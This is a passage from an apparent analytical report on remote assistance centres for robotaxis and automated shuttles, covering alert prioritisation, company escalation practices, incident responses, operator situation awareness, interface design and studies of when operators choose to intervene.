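Waymo divides the work in roughly this way, with Rider Support staff talking to passengers and Remote Assistance agents responding to the vehicle's queries about the road. The two groups could still conflict if, for instance, Rider Support ended a trip to make the car pull over while a Remote Assistance agent was suggesting a way past an obstacle. Waymo's Event Response Team may reduce this problem because it trains its members in remote assistance, dealing with the authorities and supporting riders, so one person can handle the whole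 incident.

Alerts from different vehicles need an order, and the order in which they arrived is not necessarily a good one. Suppose two requests reach the only free agent at the same moment. The first takes 10 seconds to answer and does 1 unit of harm for every second it stays open. The second takes 60 seconds and does 3 units of harm per second. Many people would start with the second because it is doing more harm, and the totals would then be

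60 × 3 + 70 × 1 = 250 units.

Starting with the quick request gives

10 × 1 + 70 × 3 = 220 units.

In general, the agent keeps total harm lowest by dividing each request's harm per second by the seconds it takes to answer, then starting with the request that has the highest ratio. That ratio is 1/10 for the first request and 3/60, or 1/20, for the second.

The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily and that the centre can estimate how long an answer will take. Neither assumption holds when someone may be injured, because a ten-second delay might make no difference or might be fatal. Harm also doesn't build up steadily when there is a deadline, such as the French 30-second limit. Alerts that may involve danger should therefore go first whatever their ratio, followed by requests close to a deadline, and the ratio can order the rest. Requests that take a long time to answer but can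 wait with little harm will keep being overtaken, so the centre also needs to move them up the queue the longer they wait.

### How companies escalate

When an alert needs more than a routine answer, Waymo passes it to a different person, while Tesla lets its operators use progressively stronger tools.

Waymo told Markey that each request goes to an available agent trained and certified for that type of request. An agent's account opens only the tools the agent is certified to use. The most complex tasks go to the Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States and are the company's most experienced agents. They respond to collisions, speak to police and riders, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

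Matching requests to certified agents means nobody has to use an unfamiliar tool under pressure, but the type of request then partly determines the response before anyone has looked at the scene. In the fourth van case, the robotaxi reports a blocked path, so the request could go to an agent certified to suggest paths. That agent would have to recognise the emergency and hand it to someone else. Waymo has not published how often such handovers happen or how long they take.

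Tesla's operators start with advice and path changes, then move to discrete commands such as a system reboot or a new destination, and take direct control at up to 10 mph only if everything else fails. Tesla told Markey that the ADS has to grant access for this "final escalation maneuver". In one part of its letter, Tesla says operators can take over at 2 mph or less, and in another it says the vehicle must start from a standstill. The system also checks the connection and the vehicle's health before it accepts commands.

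Tesla orders its steps from least to most control rather than by urgency. If a car is stuck on a tram track, trying every weaker option first could take longer than is safe for the passengers. Tesla described no exception for such a case. Its internal procedures may include one, or its operators may get through the early steps in a few seconds, but an outsider judging the system would want to know which.

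Motional's last resort is to send field staff to the stopped vehicle. Interiano says that an Aurora truck that gets no reply should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. An unanswered request therefore ends in a stop, much as an unanswered press of the French button does.

### The response to the Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. The girl had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo vehicle, which had no passengers, was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with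 minor injuries.

An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the vehicle directions to the kerb a little further north, where it stayed until the police arrived. The agent dealt first with possible injury, then with a vehicle standing in a traffic lane, and then left it where the police could examine it, which is the order the four questions would suggest.

The second step required some care because the NTSB places the girl on the east kerb, where a northbound vehicle would normally pull over. Before sending the car there, the agent needed to know where she was and whether anyone had gone to help her. A path that was clear when the agent first looked might have become blocked as parents and teachers arrived. The preliminary account gives no times for the agent's actions, so we can judge their order but not their speed.

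In its letter to Markey the following month, Waymo wrote that its vehicles are designed to pull over after a collision with or without an agent's confirmation. In Santa Monica, the vehicle first stopped in its lane and later moved to the kerb with an agent's directions. Stopping immediately is probably better when a child has just fallen beside the vehicle. But it meant that a person helped decide when the vehicle could safely move again, which is one of the decisions Koopman considers a matter of life and death.

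### Riders who do not wake up

The relevance of an alert is harder to judge when a passenger is asleep, because the agent may not be able to tell sleep from a medical emergency. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes a Los Angeles rider, Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep on a six-minute trip. A Waymo assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers and finally called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended.

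Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or about 11 a month. A fuller version of the story, Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, adds that Austin officials put San Francisco's total at 250 for 2025. Agents usually try the speakers and cabin cameras before calling 911. If the agent cannot say whether the rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. A commander in the local ambulance service said only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital.

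The rule for setting alert thresholds also applies to these calls. If 3% of unresponsive riders need urgent help, calling is worthwhile when a missed emergency is more than about 32 times as bad as a needless call-out (0.97 divided by 0.03). A missed heart attack is surely more than 32 times as bad, so the calls seem justified even though almost all of them are false alarms. The 3% is a rough figure, since some riders may need treatment on the spot and others may go to hospital as a precaution.

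The company and the city may still weigh a needless call differently, because it costs the company very little, while the city pays for the crew and has fewer people free for other emergencies. In the same article, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that local governments are "massively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated driving. A company that paid for each call-out would have more reason to check whether a rider was breathing before calling.

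Better information would help agents more than a stricter rule about when to call emergency services. An agent who could see a rider's chest rise and fall could tell the dispatcher, who might then send fewer people. The company could also send its own staff to knock on the window. But they are a poor substitute for emergency responders when the agent can't tell whether the rider is breathing, because they may take longer to arrive and cannot treat a heart attack.

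The delay in Kasendar's case matters as much as the decision to call firefighters. It is unclear when the agent first noticed him or how much of the hour the agent spent trying to wake him. Calling firefighters was excessive if the agent had good reason to think he was only asleep, but an hour was far too long to wait if the agent could not tell. A time limit would help. For example, agents could be required to call if, after two minutes, the rider has not responded and they have not seen any breathing.

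In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital. Waymo said in a statement reported by Fortune (2025) that its support team detected "unusual activity" in the car, called to check on the rider and alerted 911. When the possible harm is this serious, an operator does not need to be certain what is wrong before sending help.

### How well people pick out relevant alerts

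An experiment with simulated vehicles gives some idea of how often people overlook important alerts. Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a copy of a control station that the car-parts company Valeo uses to supervise four vehicles at once. Sixteen people used it both on physical screens and in a virtual-reality headset. With each version, they spent one session only monitoring the vehicles and another monitoring them while driving a simulated vehicle.

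In each 15-minute session, participants saw 36 alerts. They had to respond to the 18 relevant ones by saying a keyword and ignore the other 18. The alerts came 20 to 30 seconds apart. Each stayed visible for five seconds, and participants had seven seconds from its appearance to respond.

When participants were only monitoring, they reacted about as quickly in virtual reality as at the physical screens but missed 7.6% more alerts. Compared with only monitoring, participants who also had to drive missed 27.4% more alerts at the screens and 26.1% more in virtual reality, and took about a quarter longer to react. They also reported a 16.5% higher task load with the headset than with the screens.

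Two follow-up studies, with 24 participants each, tested improvements. A screen layout designed only for monitoring shortened reaction times by 11.6% and lowered reported task load by about 15%, but only on physical screens. With a newer headset, participants reacted as quickly as they did at a physical display, and half of them preferred the headset.

These results concern recognition more than judgement, because Kalamkar and colleagues told the participants what counted as relevant: heavy traffic on the vehicle's route, a battery symbol that fell to one bar rather than two, and a camera feed that was frozen rather than slow. In a real service, a battery at one bar may be unimportant if the car is about to reach its depot, and a slow feed may matter a great deal if the operator is about to approve a path. The participants never had to make that kind of decision, choose between two alerts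 or select a response. The researchers describe the alerts as placeholders, since a real system might detect such things automatically.

The effect of driving is probably the most useful finding for control centre designers. If people miss more alerts while driving even when they know which ones matter, they are unlikely to do better when they also have to judge relevance. An operator who takes direct control of one vehicle should therefore stop receiving alerts from the others. Tesla's software already assigns requests to operators, so it could easily enforce this, but Tesla did not tell Markey whether it does.

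## Showing the operator the scene

An operator who opens a request has usually never seen the vehicle's surroundings before. To answer well, they need situation awareness, which means perceiving what is in the scene, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley developed this three-part description with military pilots, and researchers later applied it to drivers. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) is an early account of why remote operators are worse placed than pilots or drivers. A remote operator has to "drop in" on a vehicle and work out from video what a driver would have picked up from being inside it.

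### What the operator of a stopped shuttle has to work out

Suppose an automated shuttle has stopped in front of a puddle that reflects the buildings around it, and its software cannot determine whether the way is clear. The operator first has to perceive a dark, shiny patch across the lane and a cyclist coming up behind. Then they have to understand that the patch is water, that the software has probably misclassified a reflection as an object, and that the shuttle can drive through if the water is shallow. They also have to anticipate that the cyclist may swerve round the puddle and into the shuttle's path.

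Judging the scene is harder from a distance. A flat picture gives few cues to depth, so the operator can't easily judge how far away or how deep a puddle is. Without an audio feed, they can't hear water gushing from a burst pipe. They can't feel the vehicle move, so they don't know whether it braked gently or hard, or whether a wheel is against the kerb. They also missed the minutes before the alert. If three cars drove through the puddle without trouble in that time, knowing this would help the operator more than studying the water.

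Mutzenich and colleagues showed ten people eight driving videos and asked them what was happening and what would happen next. The answers mixed the two, and the team concluded that people work out both at once. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) then analysed 94 people's answers to 48 questions about 16 videos. The questions grouped by subject, such as road layout or other road users, and not by Endsley's three parts (perceiving, understanding and anticipating). One video showed a maintenance vehicle parked on the verge, and viewers who recognised its purpose could infer that a worker was probably on foot further along. An interface that puts the facts on one screen and the predictions on another would therefore suit operators badly.

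### How long operators take to catch up

There is no single figure for how long operators need to understand a scene, partly because researchers have timed different things. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) timed how long people took to clear a stopped shuttle for a left turn. Those times included waiting for a gap in the traffic, so they don't show how quickly people understood the junction. Quicker decisions were associated with more collisions. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compared ways of guiding vehicles past roadworks, measured how long requests went unattended. That time rose with the number of requests an operator had open, but it doesn't include the time the operator needs to understand the scene after turning to a request.

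*FAR OUT* (Graf, 2024) came closer to a direct measurement. Eighteen people watched recorded street scenes in which a vehicle had met an obstacle or a closed road. They pressed a button when they felt they understood the scene well enough to take control, then answered questions about it. With plain video, they pressed after 17 seconds on average and got 31% of the answers right. With an interface that added rear views, obstacle highlighting and the predicted paths of other road users, they took 35 seconds and got 51% right.

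The people with plain video felt ready when they could answer less than a third of the questions, so an operator's own sense of readiness is a poor guide. Graf also fitted a line to the results, which shows scores rising by five percentage points for every extra ten seconds of viewing and reaching 60% at about 50 seconds. This estimate is loose because time explained only 19% of the variation in scores, and the people who looked for longer may have been more careful. Graf's participants were also preparing to drive, and an operator who only has to say whether a patch is water may need less time.

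Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers inside a car needed about 7 seconds to regain awareness. The in-car and remote tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but a designer who uses the in-car figure for a remote centre will probably allow too little time.

### From the incoming message to the log entry

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, built a workstation for answering such requests and tested it with the puddle. It has seven screens. Three show video, and three below them show the vehicle's technical state, a list of requests and a map. The seventh is a touchscreen for the operator's instructions. The puddle request goes through these steps:

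1. The message "Detection situation unclear" appears in the list, with the vehicle's identity and position.
2. The operator clicks "Accept" and so takes responsibility for the incident.
3. The message moves to the list of current tasks, where its status is "active".
4. The operator clicks "Details", which brings up the live video, the vehicle's technical details and a map centred on it.
5. A dialogue box displays the question "Can vehicle proceed?"
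6. The operator studies the scene and clicks "Yes, allow further travel".
7. A window opens for checking the prerequisites.
8. The status changes to "completed", and the software makes an entry in the operating log.

Other requests require more work from the operator at step 5. If a parked car blocks the lane, the operator draws waypoints on the touchscreen, the software turns them into a drivable path, and the operator approves it. If the road is closed, the operator picks one of several suggested routes.

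Operators accept responsibility at step 2 but don't see the video until step 4. Accepting first stops two people from working on the same vehicle, but it also means nobody can glance at a waiting request to see whether someone is lying in the road. A still image in the message would help. The prerequisite check comes after the operator has clicked "Yes" and presumably made up their mind, so it would probably be more useful before the question.

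Thirty-four people with the engineering qualifications that German law requires for the job tried the workstation. Each handled the puddle, a blocked lane and a closed road three times, once with no other task and twice while doing a memory task. In the memory task, they heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous one (the easier version) or the one before that (the harder version).

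| Average result | No memory task | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request | 6.4 to 7.6 s | 6.2 to 6.3 s | 5.9 to 6.2 s |
| Acceptance to completion, puddle | 33 s | 29 s | 34 s |
| Acceptance to completion, blocked lane | 51 s | 47 s | 54 s |
| Acceptance to completion, closed road | 46 s | 45 s | 54 s |
| Self-rated awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.4 to 7.8 | 7.0 to 7.2 | 5.9 to 6.1 |
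| Self-rated workload (1 to 21) | 6.4 to 6.7 | 8.5 to 8.8 | 10.1 to 10.6 |

The harder memory task lowered participants' awareness ratings, and they took about 7 seconds longer to finish with it than with the easier one. Neither version made them significantly slower than having no memory task, probably because everyone did the trials without the memory task first and had gained practice by the time they did the others. Participants rated the workstation's usability at 76 out of 100, which is between "good" and "excellent" on the usual interpretation of that scale.

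Schrank and colleagues concluded that participants had sufficient situation awareness, but the evidence is the participants' own ratings. None of the three scenarios required participants to refuse a request, and the workstation displayed a suggested action, such as "Give Clearance". A participant could have finished quickly by clicking "Yes" without looking at the puddle. The study shows that trained people can work through routine requests in under a minute, but not whether they would notice a request they should refuse.

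### Which cameras to show

The height of the camera seems to make little difference. In the left-turn experiment, Schrank and colleagues had 37 people clear a shuttle to turn across a busy junction where the traffic signals had failed. They saw the junction from the driver's position, from directly above, or from above and behind the shuttle. Participants decided slightly faster when viewing from directly above than from above and behind, but on average the view made no significant difference to collisions, awareness or workload.

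The choice of view mattered more in fog, but the paper is inconsistent about which raised view did worse. Its discussion gives the view from behind in one place and the view from directly above in another, and its list of camera settings appears to swap the two.

In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle*, Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham (2024) had 148 people drive a simulated vehicle remotely. Participants finished most tasks faster and reported less frustration and mental demand with a roof camera than with one at a driver's eye level, but they collided just as often. A roof camera therefore looks like a sensible default for comfort and speed, though the study tested remote driving, which a remote assistant does not do.

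Mutzenich found that people understood a driving scene less well when they saw a rear view alongside the front view. But the rear view is essential if the operator is about to send a stopped vehicle into the next lane, where a cyclist may be overtaking. It therefore makes sense to show the rear and side cameras only when the proposed movement requires them.

Operators also need extra camera views to be within easy reach. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023) gave fifteen employees of the truck maker Scania ten simulated trucks to look after. When the employees had to drive one, they complained of a narrow field of view, but they made little use of the other camera views because they had to roll their chairs to a different workstation to see them.

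A headset is another way to widen the view. Mutzenich found that people watching 360-degree video made faster and more accurate choices with a headset than with a screen. But participants in a study by Kalamkar and colleagues missed more alerts in virtual reality. A headset may suit an operator studying one vehicle better than one watching several.

### How much of the past to replay

The case for replay rests mostly on argument. Graf points out that a driver in the car knows what happened before a request and why the car made it, while a remote operator knows neither. Some of Graf's participants asked for more information about the vehicle's initial state. Replay would also settle the puddle question immediately if it showed other cars driving through the puddle.

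However, replay takes time and shows a scene that is out of date. A 30-second clip at triple speed takes 10 seconds to watch, which is a lot to add when people with plain video feel ready after 17 seconds. An operator could also mistake the replay for live video and miss a pedestrian who has since stepped off the kerb.

No study here compares clips of different lengths, so any suggested length is a guess. A reasonable starting point would be to show the last 20 or 30 seconds before the vehicle stopped, sped up in a smaller, clearly labeled window, while the live view stays in its usual place. The operator could rewind further to answer questions such as how long a van has been parked.

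### What the ADS detected and what it intends

Cameras sometimes don't show operators enough. The left-turn experiment included fog that cut visibility to 25 metres. In half of the trials, boxes drawn from simulated sensor data marked the road users that mattered for the turn. Fog led to more collisions and poorer awareness when there were no boxes, but with them people did about as well as in clear air. The boxes also lowered workload, but people took longer to decide, either because they checked more carefully or because they had more to take in.

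Heavy rain may matter less. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, a study in which people took over a simulated car through the console of a surgical robot, dropped heavy rain from its scenarios because an earlier version had found no significant effect. But that version had only seven participants, too few to show that rain is harmless.

Graf tried marking the problem with a warning sign. The method generates a new image from the software's labels for each part of the camera image, then compares it with the original. The sign appears where the two differ, because the labels there are probably wrong. After seven seconds, people who saw the sign answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 10% for those who did not. After ten seconds, people who saw the sign scored 80%, while those who did not scored 50% according to the thesis's text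 and 37.5% according to its table. Each average comes from only four or five people, so the finding that the sign helped is more believable than the size of the improvement.

Operators also need to know what the vehicle plans to do. In one of Andersson and colleagues' scenarios, a bathtub blocks the road and the truck requests permission to cross the side line. Blue lines on the video show its planned route, so the operator can see what they are permitting. Participants wanted more of this kind of help, including a forecast of how a change would affect deliveries.

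The map is less useful than its usual prominence suggests. Graf's participants found it too prominent and not helpful for their tasks, and Andersson and colleagues' participants made little use of theirs. An operator needs a map to handle a request about a closed road but can handle one about a puddle without it.

### Whether the vehicle's interpretation steers the operator

An operator who sees a box labelled "water" before looking at the video may stop looking. This would defeat the purpose of the request, which is to get a second opinion. Suppose the software's interpretation is wrong in 10% of requests, and an operator who looks at the video alone is also wrong in 10%. If their mistakes are independent and the question has a yes-or-no answer, both are wrong in only 1% of requests. They disagree in 18%, and the operator can look at those again. An operator who simply adopts the software's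 interpretation is wrong in 10%, with no disagreement to prompt another look. (Real mistakes will overlap, since a reflection that fools the software may fool a person too, so the gain from a separate look is smaller than this.)

The studies above offer little direct evidence on this worry. The surgical-console study included false alarms, but its participants were taking over the driving, which differs from an assistant's task of identifying an object. In the left-turn experiment, people took longer with the boxes, which is some evidence against blind acceptance, but no condition had a missing or misplaced box. At the 2023 workstation, the suggested action was always correct.

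Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* reports lower awareness among operators who had expectations about the obstacles ahead, which fits the worry. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* supports openness. It tested explanations of a car's decisions with 100 people, using replays of real drives in Las Vegas, and concluded that the explanations improved people's understanding of how the car works. But an operator who understands the car better may still misread the road. That understanding might help the operator spot the software's mistakes, or it might make those mistakes seem reasonable.

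Until someone tests how remote assistants respond to wrong labels, the safer design is to show the operator where the problem is before showing the software's label for it. Graf's warning sign, for example, marks a place without naming an object. The operator would identify the object before the label appears, and look again if the two differ. Even a mark without a label could draw attention away from something important beside it, so the wider view should stay visible. In fog, however, the boxes should be on from the start, because the operator cannot identify a cyclist the camera does not show. The operator also needs to know that the sensors may have missed someone.

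### How to word the reason, and when to use sound

An operator learns very little from "Detection situation unclear", which could refer to a puddle, a plastic bag or a child behind a parked car. "Can vehicle proceed?" is also broad, because it covers the puddle, the cyclist and everything else near the shuttle. A more useful message would be "Dark area across lane, 8 metres ahead. Cannot determine whether it is solid." The operator would know where to look and which fact is missing. The message should also include the intended movement, because few of the scenarios that Medojevic and colleagues derived for the Birmingham shuttle were about perception alone.

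If the software misidentifies the problem, a precise message directs the operator to look in the wrong place, whereas a vague one at least leaves them searching. This is a matter of judgement, because none of these studies compared different wordings of the same request. A message that states what the sensors measured, without a diagnosis, keeps most of the benefit of precision.

Sound can help operators understand a scene. The study of armoured vehicles found higher awareness when a cue used two senses instead of one. In a pilot test, Mutzenich and colleagues noticed that road noise gave viewers clues to speed, so they removed it to give everyone in the main study the same information. For a stopped vehicle, the sounds worth sending are probably those from sources the cameras miss, such as a siren on a side street or someone banging on the door.

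But operators can miss an alert even when it comes with a sound, as several did when Andersson and colleagues displayed each alert in three places and played a sound with it. Speech can also interfere with the operator's thinking. At the 2023 workstation, operators heard the memory task and saw the vehicle's request on the screens, but the harder version of the task still lowered their awareness. An operator should not have to talk to a worried passenger while deciding whether the way is clear. It seems reasonable to play a short tone for each new request, let the operator choose whether to hear live sound from outside, and have a colleague talk to the passenger.

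### What should be on the screen before an answer

The workstation could keep the "Yes" button inactive until the items below are on the main display. In *Introducing ROADS*, operators handling a single request looked only at that display. The lock should apply only to answers that let the vehicle move, because an operator must always be able to keep it stopped or call an ambulance.

- **Live video of the whole intended path, with a warning if the picture is delayed or frozen.** Andersson and colleagues' participants struggled to get an overview from a narrow view.
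- **A mark on the place that caused the request.** Graf's participants understood more in seven seconds with one, though the groups were tiny.
- **The question and the planned movement, drawn on the video.** The support comes from the bathtub scenario and from what participants asked for, and nobody measured the effect on errors.
- **Boxes around other road users when visibility is poor.** This has the best support, because boxes reduced collisions among 37 people in a controlled experiment.
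- **Rear and side views if the vehicle will change lane, pull out or reverse.** Mutzenich's result is the reason for leaving them off at other times.
- **A short, labelled replay within one click.** The operator should not have to watch it every time, since its value is plausible but untested.

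## Deciding whether to act or wait

An operator who understands the scene still has to decide whether to step in right away, which can interrupt a vehicle that was about to move off by itself, or to wait and risk leaving it blocking a street. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses incidents in which first responders had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving functions by hand.

How long an operator can wait depends largely on where the vehicle has stopped. *Automated vehicles* (2026), an analysis of what happens after a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, puts the risk of standing on a hard shoulder only slightly above the accepted level, so the operator can leave the vehicle there and decide later. If the vehicle has stopped in a traffic lane, the operator must decide whether it is too dangerous to move it slowly to the shoulder.

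### An experiment with a missing alert

The most direct evidence on how operators choose between acting and waiting comes from a Coventry University study, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026). In the study, 24 people monitored simulated fleets of 3, 5, 7 and 9 vehicles, with a separate 15-minute trial for each fleet size. They watched videos of the vehicles on a single large screen and looked for any that were stuck or had stopped driving properly. They passed those vehicles to an imaginary colleague and did not advise or drive them.

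Each video had a timer that showed how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a text message such as "Stopped In Congestion". The message included a request for help if the vehicle needed it. A coloured border showed the vehicle's estimate of the risk. The instructions explained that green meant the vehicle had not stopped, amber meant it had stopped but probably only for a while, and red meant it might have stopped for good. The border normally turned amber after the vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds.

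The average stop lasted about 20 seconds. Roughly once every ten minutes, each vehicle also made a longer stop, averaging 51 seconds, that the researchers had designed to prompt an intervention. In these stops, the vehicle sent a request for help, stayed still after a light turned green, got boxed in at a junction, or stopped for no indicated reason. Participants were not supposed to intervene in any other stops.

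In each trial, one vehicle's last stop lasted well over 10 seconds without the border turning amber. Participants intervened more often when this happened, both when help was needed (p = .004) and when it was not (p = .002), although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help. A p-value of .004 means that if the border made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a thousand.

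The amber border therefore reduced both needless and useful interventions. A company that copied it might have fewer interruptions but miss more stops where help was needed. The size of either effect is uncertain because each participant encountered only four stops without the amber border, two that needed help and two that did not.

### Whether participants felt an urge to act

Bogg and Birrell offer two psychological explanations. One is a bias towards action, a preference for doing something even when waiting would work better. The other is the Zeigarnik effect, which they describe as a tension that people feel when an event is unfinished and want to resolve. On their account, the amber border relieved the pressure by making the vehicle seem aware of its situation.

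The instructions given to participants may be a simpler explanation. When the border failed to change, participants could see a stationary vehicle with its timer running, inside a green border that was supposed to mean it had not stopped. That looks like a fault, and their job was to find faulty vehicles. An amber border meant that the stop was probably temporary, which was a good reason to wait. Participants who believed what the researchers had told them about the colours would have behaved much like participants with an urge to act.

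Another problem is that the unchanged border always came at a vehicle's last stop. By then, participants had been watching for much of the trial and may have been tired or impatient. After a trial or two, they may also have come to expect something odd near the end. A better test would place the missing alert at a random stop and add a group who never had coloured borders, for whom the absence of amber would not be conflicting evidence.

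Evidence for a bias towards action in other settings is also disputed. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, analysed 286 penalty kicks and concluded that goalkeepers, who almost always jump, would do best to stay in the centre of the goal. *Should I stay or should I go?* reanalysed those kicks, added 1,043 from the German Bundesliga, and concluded that the 2007 study was wrong.

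The bias towards action, if it exists, may depend on the job. Bar-Eli and colleagues describe it as a reversal of the more familiar bias towards inaction, and they expect this reversal where acting is the norm. The Coventry participants were there to find vehicles to hand over, so acting probably felt like the norm. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports that those watching only three vehicles tended to hand them over needlessly.

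The Zeigarnik effect is even weaker support, because it is a claim about memory, that people remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones. In *Interruption, recall and resumption*, Ghibellini and Meier pooled 38 publications and found that people recalled about 99 interrupted tasks for every 100 completed ones. They also found that people returned to interrupted tasks about 67% of the time, which is closer to what Bogg and Birrell have in mind. But those people were returning to tasks they had started themselves, and an operator has not started the vehicle's trip. Operators are also paid, and in one of the pooled studies, paying people made them less likely to resume a task.

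### People who knew the machine waited longer

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that some people act too soon. In the study, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to head for. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward to see what difference the intervention made.

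The eleven novices stepped in earlier than the more experienced participants, and their help did not significantly increase the area the robot explored. The experienced group waited until the robot was closer to being truly stuck, and their help did increase the area. In one tunnel, the robot did better without any human help. Novices were still about as confident in their interventions as the experienced group, with average confidence ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, respectively.

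One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall, because the robot sometimes found a solution in that time. This kind of knowledge seems more likely to explain the difference than a general urge to act. Remote centres could teach it by showing new operators recordings of stops that vehicles resolved without help. However, the experienced group had only five members, and the robot was in a tunnel, where it did not hold up traffic.

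### Why long stops draw more interventions

In the Coventry experiment, longer stops were associated with a higher chance that someone intervened (r = .828, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Bogg and Birrell interpret this as tension that grows while the vehicle stands still.

Some of the correlation may come from the study design, which deliberately made the stops that called for help longer. Looking only at stops that needed no help avoids this problem. These stops lasted 18.9 seconds on average, and the ones where people intervened lasted 30.4 seconds. But longer stops also give people more time to intervene. Someone with a fixed 1% chance of intervening each second would intervene in 18% of 20-second stops and 36% of 45-second stops, without becoming more impatient.

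Participants may also have been reasoning well. Suppose 5% of stopped vehicles are stuck for good and the rest move off at a steady rate, after 20 seconds on average. The probability that a vehicle is stuck after t seconds is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−t/20)).

The probability rises with time because most of the healthy vehicles have already left. It rises more slowly if ordinary stops last longer, so the table also shows the probability when they average 45 seconds.

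| Time stationary | Chance it is stuck, if ordinary stops average 20 s | Chance it is stuck, if ordinary stops average 45 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5% | 5% |
| 20 s | 13% | 8% |
| 60 s | 51% | 17% |
| 90 s | 83% | 28% |

If operators step in once the vehicle is more likely stuck than not, they should act after about 59 seconds in the first case and 132 seconds in the second. An operator who judges every stop by the timing of a traffic light will therefore interrupt many slower events that are going well. The right threshold also depends on how harmful each of the two mistakes is, as it did for the vehicle's own alerts.

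This fits the stops at which participants intervened unnecessarily.

| Reason for the stop | Share of unnecessary interventions | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 s |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 s |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 s |
| Pedestrians in the road | 6.4% | 12.3 s |

These are shares of all mistakes, so they partly reflect how often each kind of stop occurred. Still, passenger stops were the longest and gave participants the least information, because the forward camera did not show whether anyone was still boarding. One participant explained that as time passed with no new information, they began to suspect a malfunction rather than a deliberate stop. This participant was roughly making the calculation above, but by intuition and without knowing how long boarding normally takes.

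### How much judgement the operator adds

The vehicle's message influenced participants more than the timer did. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the message included a request for help and held back 94% of the time when it did not.

An operator who usually agrees with the vehicle may be using good judgement or none. If the vehicle's message is wrong at 60 of 1,000 stops, an operator who overrides exactly those 60 messages agrees with the vehicle 94% of the time. So does an operator who overrides 60 messages at random, but that operator on average catches fewer than four of the errors and wrongly overrides about 56 correct messages. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out how to test people who work with AI, therefore recommends measuring how well someone catches errors together with how well they leave correct output alone.

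For the Coventry experiment, it would be useful to know how often participants stepped in when a vehicle needed help but had not asked for it. The 94% figure combines those stops with ordinary queues and red lights, so participants may sometimes have held back when they should have stepped in.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, offer a formula for the operator's share in a decision:

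share = H(X|Y) / H(X).

Here X is what the operator does and Y is what the system indicates. H(X) is the uncertainty about the operator's action, measured in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once we know Y. The share is 0 if the indication fully determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated.

If the vehicle asks for help at 10% of its stops, the Coventry rates imply that participants intervene at 14.6% of all stops. That gives H(X) of about 0.60 bits and H(X|Y) of about 0.33 bits, so the operator's share is 56%. The formula counts every departure from the message as the operator's contribution, including careless ones, which is why the share seems oddly high for people who nearly always follow the message. A person pressing buttons at random would have a share of 100%. The formula is therefore better for identifying an operator who adds nothing than for showing that one adds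 something useful.

It did the first of these in a dairy, where a sensor signals that a milk container is empty and the operator then starts an automatic wash. If the signal is false, the wash ruins about 5,040 shekels' worth of milk and detergent, while checking a container that really is empty costs about 750 shekels in lost time. The signal is right 99.975% of the time. Operators put their own accuracy at about 90%, so even when an operator thinks the container is full, the signal has only about a 0.2% chance of being wrong. In that case, washing the container costs about 11 shekels on average and checking it about 748. The operator should therefore always follow the signal, which makes the operator's share zero.

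Douer and colleagues then described to staff a case in which an operator had followed a false signal and lost 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator they asked thought the action was mostly correct. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager held the operator in the case fully responsible.

This evidence comes from only a handful of people in one factory, but a remote centre could easily treat its staff the same way. An operator who expects blame for a wait that turns out badly has a reason to act early, whatever their psychology. Requests from an ADS should be much less reliable than the dairy's sensor, since they come from situations that are difficult for the software. The operator therefore has more to contribute. If a particular kind of message turned out to be right 99.975% of the time, the company should let the software handle it and not count the operator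 as a safeguard.

### Following advice too much and too little

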